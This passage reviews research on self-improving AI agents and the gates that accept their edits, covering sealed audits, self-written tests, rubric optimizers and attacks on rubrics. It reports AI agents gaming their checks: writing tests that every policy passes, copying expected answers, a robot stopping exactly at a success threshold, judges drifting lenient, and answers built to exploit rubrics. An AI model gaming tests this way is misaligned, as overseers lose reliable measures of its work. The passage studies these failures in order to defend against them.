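All six models scored higher on average with the sealed audit than without protection. If the audit made no difference, this would happen about one time in 64. The size of the benefit is much less certain. GPT-5.5's average doubled from 7.4 to 15.2, still half the human reference, but its three audited runs spanned 15.2 points, and the weakest probably scored no higher than the best unprotected run. Gemini's result is clearer because its averages and ranges imply that even its worst audited run scored about 17 or more, while its best unprotected run scored at most about 9.

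Forbidding weaker tests lowered the average for four of the six models, and so did requiring the policy to beat a trivial baseline. Three runs each are too few to show that the rules were harmful, but neither gave a reliable benefit. An agent can obey the first rule by adding demanding tests for situations that rarely arise in play, which makes the suite stricter but no more representative of the game. The second rule is too easy to satisfy. DeepSeek's policy was still far better than random play after it fell from 17.6 to 7.5, so a trivial baseline would probably not have stopped the drop. A gate has to compare the new policy with the one it would replace to catch that loss.

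Rollback based on the agent's own tests is the most interesting comparison, because it has nearly the same structure as the sealed audit but no outside evidence. In the table it did much worse for most models. But the table doesn't hold the number of proposals constant, so Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on four models in which every rule got the same number:

| | No protection | Own tests with rollback | Sealed audit |
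|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average loss from the run's best score | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average number of rejections | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

In this comparison, the agents' own tests produced about 80% of the audit's gain. GPT-5.5 reached 19.9 with them, compared with 7.2 in the main experiment, so these results can vary a lot. The researchers conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that much of the benefit came from refusing to overwrite a good policy and that self-written tests were sometimes good enough for that.

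The evidence for keeping the audit scores secret is also only suggestive. Revealing them lowered the average for five models and left the sixth unchanged, but the largest drop, Doubao's from 35.1 to 12.7, involves the widest ranges in the table, and Gemini lost only two points.

On three other games, the audit improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, made no difference in 2 and slightly lowered it in 1. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax lost by the maximum with or without the audit. An acceptance rule can't help an agent that never finds a good policy to protect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did find better Pong policies with the audit. GPT-5.5's score rose from −21 to −6, and Gemini's rose from −16 to −4.

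An audit can also lead to the wrong choice, as happened in a longer DeepSeek run. The harness accepted two early versions and then rejected 19 in a row. The second accepted version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. The harness kept this worse policy, so the run finished at 13.8. That was not far above the 12.2 of the unprotected run, which had also found a policy that scored 18.1 but did not keep it.

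The allowance for small losses is another weakness, because each new version is compared only with the last accepted one. If the allowance were 10%, ten successive edits could each lower the current score by that much and still pass, leaving about 35% of the original score. Also comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent this.

### How much the agent's own evidence can establish

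Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of that evidence, including test results, when an edit does no harm, and $P_-$ the distribution when the edit makes the policy worse. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence can't help distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones, and 1 if it always distinguishes them.

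A gate accepts an edit when the evidence falls in some set $A$. Its false-rejection rate is $\alpha = 1 - P_+(A)$, and its false-acceptance rate is $\beta = P_-(A)$. Adding the two gives

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big[P_+(A) - P_-(A)\big] \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

because the difference in brackets can't be larger than the total variation distance.

For example, suppose the only evidence is whether all the agent's tests pass, and they all pass after 95% of harmless edits and 85% of harmful ones. The distance is 0.10, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.90. A gate that accepts every full pass reaches this limit, with 5% false rejections and 85% false acceptances. If half of all proposed edits are harmful, 47% of the edits it accepts are harmful. Making the gate stricter only replaces false acceptances with false rejections, and under any gate at least one of the two rates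 is 45% or higher.

The bound also explains why control over the tests matters so much. If an agent writes tests that every policy passes, and the gate has no other evidence, the distance falls to 0. The suite is then another constant judge, and no rule based on its results can do better than ignoring them. An outside audit can increase the distance again. If harmless edits pass the audit 90% of the time and harmful ones 20%, the distance is at least 0.70, and the lowest possible sum of the two error rates is at most 0.30.

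The agent and the task, not the formula, determine how informative self-written tests are in practice. In the smaller Breakout experiment, the tests seem to have been informative.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a different kind of limit, which holds even if the gate can read the whole program it is judging. They call a gate sound if it never accepts an edit that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. No gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for every possible program. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Allowing the gate to make random choices doesn't help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

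Such a program is contrived, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about other programs. Their result rules out a perfect gate for all programs, but a useful gate for ordinary programs remains possible. Their second result is more relevant to everyday testing. A gate that limits how many candidates it considers and how long it runs each one can reliably find improvements in the score it measures. But there are sequences of edits in which every edit raises this limited score and lowers the true score. DeepSeek's second accepted policy, which did better in the audit and worse in the final evaluation, is a single step of this kind.

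*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of research on self-improving systems, describes a robotics experiment in which a loop kept accepting changes over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the task that the researchers cared about. The loop accepted a new skill only after the skill had passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. One test counted a reach as successful if the robot came within a certain distance of its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

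### Evaluators that evolve on purpose

Developers sometimes have good reasons to let a system change its evaluator. Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, may have no benchmark, and a judge that never changes may stop being useful as the work improves. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' review that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 14 let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. These counts are approximate because an AI assistant produced most of the classifications, and human checks on a sample corrected many of them.

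Without an outside reference, a rising score may mean only that the evaluator has become more lenient. In one self-play study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and later 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so a panel of different models would not have been a reliable fix.

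*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to get the benefits of a changing evaluator without this drift. The system evolves agents that do a task, such as writing papers or mathematical proofs, together with agents that grade the results. It divides the search into epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the work, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system develops candidate evaluators and tests them on held-out examples with outside labels, such as human grades for Olympiad proofs or decisions to accept or reject real papers. At the end of the epoch, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples.

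The comparison allows for luck. Instead of an evaluator's raw accuracy, the system uses a cautious estimate based on its $S$ successes and $F$ failures:

$$\text{low quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

The beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given the results so far. If the quantile is the 5th percentile, an evaluator that grades 8 of 10 examples correctly gets about 0.53, while one that grades 75 of 100 correctly gets about 0.67. An evaluator is therefore less likely to be promoted because of a few lucky early results.

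After promoting a new evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. Keeping those scores would mix two standards, and work that the old evaluator had graded generously could stay at the top of the ranking. The system can regrade the saved work when needed.

Iacob and colleagues compared this with a similar search that kept its evaluator fixed. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the evolving system added a code reviewer to the ordinary tests and passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, while the system with the fixed evaluator passed 75.0%. These percentages would fit a held-out set of 28 tasks. If so, the lead is two tasks.

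The results are harder to interpret where the evolved evaluators provide the main signal. A panel of four AI reviewers, including the system's own evolved reviewer, accepted on average 40.5% of the evolving system's papers and 21.8% of the fixed system's. The evolved reviewer was not responsible for the lead, because the rates without it were 43.7% and 25.7%. The choice of graders mattered more for proofs. With the system's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed prover scored 4.07. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08.

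Outside labels are also limited, because the paper reviewers were promoted based on their performance on existing papers but then graded papers from a system that was learning to write papers they would accept. One reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

To counter this, the researchers collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates. It agreed with 80% of the real decisions, slightly fewer than the more lenient reviewer did. But rewarding these rejections makes sense only if the AI-written papers deserved them, and some may have been good, since no human reviewer read them. It also meant that promotion in these runs no longer depended on outside labels alone.

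## Which checks catch a degraded judge

A few lines of code would have stopped the rubric deletion, and a person who audited the result noticed it. Some safeguards that sound stricter, including a test on repositories the optimizer had never seen, would probably have missed it, because applying a faulty measurement to new items can repeat the fault.

### Output format and unreadable answers

Wahi's current system includes a check that takes little compute. A program applies the proposed edit to a copy of the prompt, then confirms that the copy still parses and that its task definition and required output format haven't changed. In the incident, the judge's answers contained none of the expected fields, so the edit had probably removed the format instructions along with the criteria. If so, this check would have rejected it. But an edit that deleted the criteria and kept the format could pass.

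Running the edited judge on a few items gives better evidence, because the harness can count how many answers it can read. It can reject any prompt that produces fewer than, say, 95% readable answers, or record the largest possible error for each unreadable answer. Either policy would have stopped the deletion, but neither would stop a prompt like "Always answer 3", because the harness could read every answer.

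### Controls that ignore the work or the criteria

A constant control compares the judge's error with that of the best constant score for the same labels. The constant's error can be computed from the labels alone, without model calls. The emptied prompt could at best tie with this control, so requiring every candidate to beat it would have blocked the edit. The original judge would also have failed, which would have shown the engineers that it was worse than a fixed score.

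The same comparison can change how a published result looks. Pu and colleagues tested their optimizer, RubricWorld, on 2,596 student essays that humans had scored from 1 to 6. Of these, 954 have a score of 3, so a judge that always answers 3 would match 36.7% of the labels. With gpt-5-mini as the judge, the original rubric matched 18.2% and the best rival optimizer's rubric 24.1%, both far below the constant, while RubricWorld's rubric matched 46.7%. With a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, RubricWorld's rubric matched 34.9%, slightly below the constant. That judge still distinguished better essays from worse ones, since its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.33 and a constant judge's would be 0.

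An emptied-rubric control runs the same judge with the criteria removed. The format instructions stay in, since without them the control would score worse simply because the parser couldn't read its answers. If the full rubric scores no better than the control, the criteria contribute nothing that the metric can detect. Darshan and Divekar's starting prompt, "Rate from 1 to 5", was close to such a control, and in six of their ten configurations no optimized prompt beat it.

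Both controls set a low bar, like the trivial baseline in the Atari experiments, so a gate also has to compare each candidate with the current judge.

### Why a holdout would have approved the deletion

A holdout consists of labelled cases that the optimizer never sees. It exposes edits that work only on familiar items, but a constant score doesn't depend on the items at all. If $P(y)$ is the share of items with label $y$, the emptied prompt's expected mean absolute error (MAE) is

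$$\mathrm{MAE}_3 = \sum_{y=1}^{5} P(y)\,|y-3|$$

The constant's error stays the same on any new set of repositories with the same label distribution. The original judge's error should also stay about the same, because nobody had tuned that judge to the old set. The constant therefore keeps its expected advantage of 0.04.

If a holdout contained eight new repositories from the same distribution as the 25 invented ones in the earlier example, the constant would have about a 64% chance of doing at least as well as the original judge. With a thousand, the chance would be about 92%, so a larger holdout would make the gate more likely to approve the deletion. Splitting the data so that both parts contain the same mix of labels, normally good practice, also preserves the constant's advantage.

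Wahi's system warns of overfitting when the score rises on the training cases but not on the held-out cases. The emptied prompt would tend to raise both scores, so this warning would probably not appear.

Holdouts are still useful against overfitting if they are large enough. In Wahi's largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held out, one run of the optimizer raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases (nine more passes) and 10.5 points on the held-out cases (two more). Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement carried over to new cases, but rerunning an unchanged suite can change the number of passes by one. Wahi's other holdouts contain only four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have none.

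### A rejection that the reviewer can't overrule

Wahi's system combines several checks into one acceptance rule. The Teacher, the LLM that reviews proposed edits, has no power to approve an edit that fails a mechanical check. Write $S$ for the current prompt, $p$ for an edit and $S \oplus p$ for the edited prompt. Let $M(p)$ be 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, $T(p)$ be 1 if the Teacher approves it, and $R$ be the pass rate on the training cases. The system applies the edit only if

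$$M(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(p) = 1$$

and then keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

The first stage takes almost no compute, so it runs before the Teacher's review and the rerun of the suite, which takes far more. It checks the format and rejects any edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, or tells the agent to open files, browse or run commands. The limit on changed instructions rises to five when the model that diagnoses errors recommends restructuring.

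These caps slow the accumulation of narrow rules, but they limit the number of edits, not how much text each edit removes. Replacing a whole rubric with a placeholder could count as a single edit. Limiting deletions, for example to a fifth of the rubric at a time, would address this.

The Teacher then reads the change. It checks whether a new rule would hold for unfamiliar cases, whether the prompt stays well organized and concise, and whether the agent could follow the instruction. It also looks for passages of about ten words or more copied from a training case, and for names that appear in only one training case. Anyone who reads the diff should notice a missing rubric, but is much less likely to notice that a sensible-looking rule makes the judge worse.

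Over roughly fifty iterations on ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The six edits in the first row had passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher had approved them. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, equivalent to a drop from eight passes to three in a nine-case suite. Neither the mechanical checks nor the Teacher had found a problem in the text, and only running the edited prompt exposed the damage. Some of the smaller drops may have been noise.

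The rest of the record is weaker than the total suggests. Wahi says that the two rejections for too many examples occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per edit while the gate allowed one. The placeholder entry conflicts with Wahi's account that the gate promoted that edit. The mechanical checks' clearest successes are therefore catching the three edits with forbidden instructions and the impossible case. No one counted the harmful edits that got through, so the 13 don't provide a detection rate.

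Wahi acknowledges that gaps remain. The Teacher is itself an LLM judge, and it reads text that another model wrote to win its approval. The mechanical checks catch only what they list, so an edit containing an instruction to open a file could pass if its wording isn't on the list. Wahi also lists three of eleven failure types as having no mechanical remedy.

Format checks and edit caps can miss a judge that gets the severity of errors wrong. In one case, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for overlooking a stray semicolon elsewhere in the same clause. The judge's answer was readable and its prompt was intact, so neither check would have caught the problem.

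The acceptance rule was designed for editing an agent's prompt. In judge calibration, $R$ would be the agreement metric, and the last condition would be the same comparison that promoted the emptied rubric. Only the first two conditions could then stop a similar edit.

### Canary cases and sealed audits

A canary case has an expected answer that a system would give only if it had copied it. Wahi's first canary was the case that had exposed the agents' copying. It mistakenly required them to flag a period in a standard contract preamble as a fatal violation. A canary can reveal a leak even when the developers don't know how the answers got out. It fails if an agent copies selectively and deliberately avoids the canary's expected answer, though Wahi has not observed this.

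A canary would not have caught the deleted rubric, because that judge had no access to the answers, and its constant 3 would match an impossible label only if the label happened to be 3. Developers also have to keep failed canaries away from the optimizer. Otherwise it may treat the impossible answer as an error to fix and add a rule about periods, much as it deleted the tax rules to match a wrong label.

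Judge calibration could include cases where the right score is obvious. For example, an empty folder should get a 1 for code quality, and a judge that gives it a 3 probably isn't grading the submission.

In the Atari experiments by Guo and colleagues, a sealed audit that measured actual play mostly worked better than the agents' own tests. But an audit of the repository judge that used the original gate's harness and MAE would also have favored a constant score of 3. Hiding the test cases protects against overfitting to them but doesn't fix a flawed metric.

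### Measuring repairs and damage separately

RubricWorld replaces the single average with two rates. For each pair of neighboring scores, it asks whether an answer deserves the higher side. At the boundary between 3 and 4, for example, a judge is right if it gives at least 4 to work that humans scored 4 or more, and at most 3 to the rest. Grading the same answers before and after an edit gives

$$C = \frac{\text{wrong decisions that the edit corrects}}{\text{all decisions that were wrong before}}$$

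$$D = \frac{\text{right decisions that the edit spoils}}{\text{all decisions that were right before}}$$

The edit mentioned earlier corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of 80 right ones, so its $C$ is 0.30 and its $D$ is 0.025.

These rates catch the constant judge. On the 25 invented repositories, replacing the original judge with a constant 3 corrects all nine wrong decisions at the boundary between 3 and 4 but makes nine of the 16 right ones wrong. The MAE improves by 0.04, but $D$ is 0.56, so any reasonable limit on new errors would block the edit.

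RubricWorld also predicts which edits are worth testing. In each round, a language model proposes five edits that target one kind of error. A set of prediction models, trained on the measured effects of earlier edits, estimates $C$ and $D$ for each. The system tests the most promising edit and adds the result to the models' training data, even if it rejects the edit. The predictions take the current rubric into account because the same edit can improve one rubric and harm another. In one example, an edit corrected 41 essays and harmed 10 when it followed one earlier change, but corrected 7 and harmed 23 when it followed another.

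To be kept, the edit must pass a final test on unused answers. The lower confidence limit for $C$ must be at least 0.80, and the upper limit for $D$ must be at most 0.08. Using confidence limits makes it harder for an edit to pass by luck.

The results favor RubricWorld in 20 of 27 comparisons across three datasets, three judges and three metrics. Its advantage was largest on the essays and less consistent on short answers. For the essays graded by gpt-5-mini, Pu and colleagues also compared acceptance rules:

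| Rule for keeping an edit | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effects only | 0.412 | 14.2% |
| Observed rates on test answers | 0.460 | 7.8% |
| Confidence limits | 0.451 | 3.2% |

The confidence limits more than halved the damage but slightly reduced agreement. That seems worthwhile, though the result comes from three runs on one dataset with one judge.

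The required $C$ of 0.80 is hard to reconcile with these results. The edits that RubricWorld selected corrected only 16.2% of the targeted errors on average, and the example had a $C$ of 0.30. If the gate had enforced the limit, it would have rejected most edits, and it is unclear how the rubric could then have improved so much. The case for measuring damage separately doesn't depend on the exact limit, but developers should test these settings before copying them.

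The method also needs many labels. At 95% confidence for each limit, the smallest sample on which an edit could pass has 14 wrong decisions and 36 right ones, and the edit would have to correct all 14 without spoiling any of the 36. Pu and colleagues could reserve 1,500 essays for these tests, but Wahi had 54 repositories in total.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Labelled examples may not include the answers a model will learn to write once a rubric becomes its reward. Developers can look for such answers in advance by asking another model to exploit the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with 169 questions that can't be answered from the supplied documents.

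In one case, the question requires a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet still gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer that exploited this error scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

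The test has four steps. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without any hint that the question is unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer, $a^*$, and a prepared honest one, $a_0$. A final model, called the oracle, compares $a^*$ with a certificate, a list of the claims that the evidence does and does not permit. With $J$ as the score under the rubric, an exploit succeeds if

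$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad\text{and}\quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

Ties count as exploits, so a rubric that gives every answer the same score fails whenever the attack is dishonest. A rubric that always rewards refusing to answer could still pass, so the benchmark also contains 48 questions with good answers.

Across 150 questions, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On a harder set of 45 questions, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Attackers exploited a generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers on 64% of this set, a lower rate than for rubrics written by seven of the eleven models. The comparison is partly unfair because the set contains questions on which at least two of three earlier models had already failed. Attackers failed in all 45 attempts to exploit rubrics based on the certificates, so rubrics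 for these questions can withstand the attacks.

A warning in the prompt helped only somewhat. When Qin and colleagues told the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, the number of exploited rubrics on the hard set fell from 16 to 10 for Opus 5, from 19 to 16 for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 30 to 22 for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons.

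The exact rates depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks the certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle and kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed. Opus 5 counted 15 exploits, GPT-5.6-sol 34 and Gemini-3.8-flash 30. The other two models also flagged all 15 of Opus 5's cases, but they used the same certificates, some of which may contain mistakes. The test is good at producing specific exploits for a person to inspect, but less reliable as a measure of how safe a rubric is.

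*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also repairs the rubric. An attacker writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect, such as naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. The attack counts only if the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and an LLM reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain intact. This repeats for at most seven rounds.

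The repaired rubrics were better at choosing the preferred answer from a pair. Average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. The improvement was smaller when the attacker didn't write a deliberately bad answer. Accuracy reached 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects and no judge confirmed a flaw. The improvement also varied with the model that wrote the rubrics. On one group of tests, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% for rubrics by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% for those by GLM-5.1.

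Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards to train three small models. These rubrics led to the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. GPT-4.1 graded the trained models, so some of the gains could reflect its preferences.

The acceptance rule for repairs is weak against a new criterion that no answer could satisfy. Such a criterion would make the bad answer fail, so the system relies on the LLM reviewer to reject it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can also enter the rubric. Testing each repair on human-labelled answers, as RubricWorld does, would show whether it had made any correct grades wrong.

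### Countermeasures against preference drift

Preference drift is harder to catch because the edited rubric still does well on the benchmark that developers check. Ding and colleagues tried three common countermeasures on the rubrics they had deliberately designed to cause it. They gave the judge a few correctly graded examples, took a majority vote among three judges, or required the rubric to maintain its accuracy on a second benchmark. The table gives the accuracy lost in the domain of use, in percentage points:

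| Domain of use | No countermeasure | Examples | Three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world requests | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Each countermeasure reduced the loss in some settings, but none removed it consistently. The examples had little effect, even though the table shows the better of the results with two and four examples. The second benchmark cut three of the losses by between a third and just over half, but did not reduce the largest. Differences of a point or less may be noise.

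The panel probably failed because a faulty rubric can lead several judges to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote doesn't cancel. The rubric that caused the 27.9-point loss also reduced Gemma's accuracy from 0.822 to 0.605 and DeepSeek's from 0.731 to 0.543.

The damage did become visible when Ding and colleagues used the judge's choices to train other models and had an outside LLM compare the results. Even when they trained and tested on the benchmark's own domain, the model trained with the drifted rubric won only 43.1% of comparisons in one setting and 33.7% in another. But training a model to test a rubric takes a lot of compute. Labelling a sample from the domain of use is a more direct test, because drift is defined as a loss of agreement in that domain.

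### Matching checks to failures

The entries below mostly follow from what each check measures, not from experiments that compared the checks directly.

| Failure | Checks likely to catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted rubric with a silent fallback | Counting unreadable answers as errors, constant control, reading the edit, limit on new errors | Holdout, canary case, cap on the number of edits |
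| A prompt that always gives a readable 3 | Constant control, reading the edit, limit on new errors | Format check, holdout scored by MAE |
| Criteria deleted, format intact | Emptied-rubric control, reading the edit | Format check, counting unreadable answers |
| Overfitting to a few labels | Large holdout, sealed audit | Format check, small holdout, often reading the edit |
| Wrong labels | Expert review of the labels | Holdout with the same labelling error |
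| Copied answers | Canary case, removing access to the answers | Pass-rate gate |
| Preference drift | Labelled sample from the domain of use, sometimes a second benchmark | Holdout from the original benchmark, reading the edit, often a panel of judges |
| Phrases that please a fixed judge | Human grading before and after the edit | Holdout graded by the same judge |
| A rubric that rewards bad answers | Attacks before training, comparison of answers without the rubric | A stronger verifier with the same rubric |
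| Self-written tests that become too easy | Sealed audit of actual performance | A ban on weakening the tests, trivial baseline |
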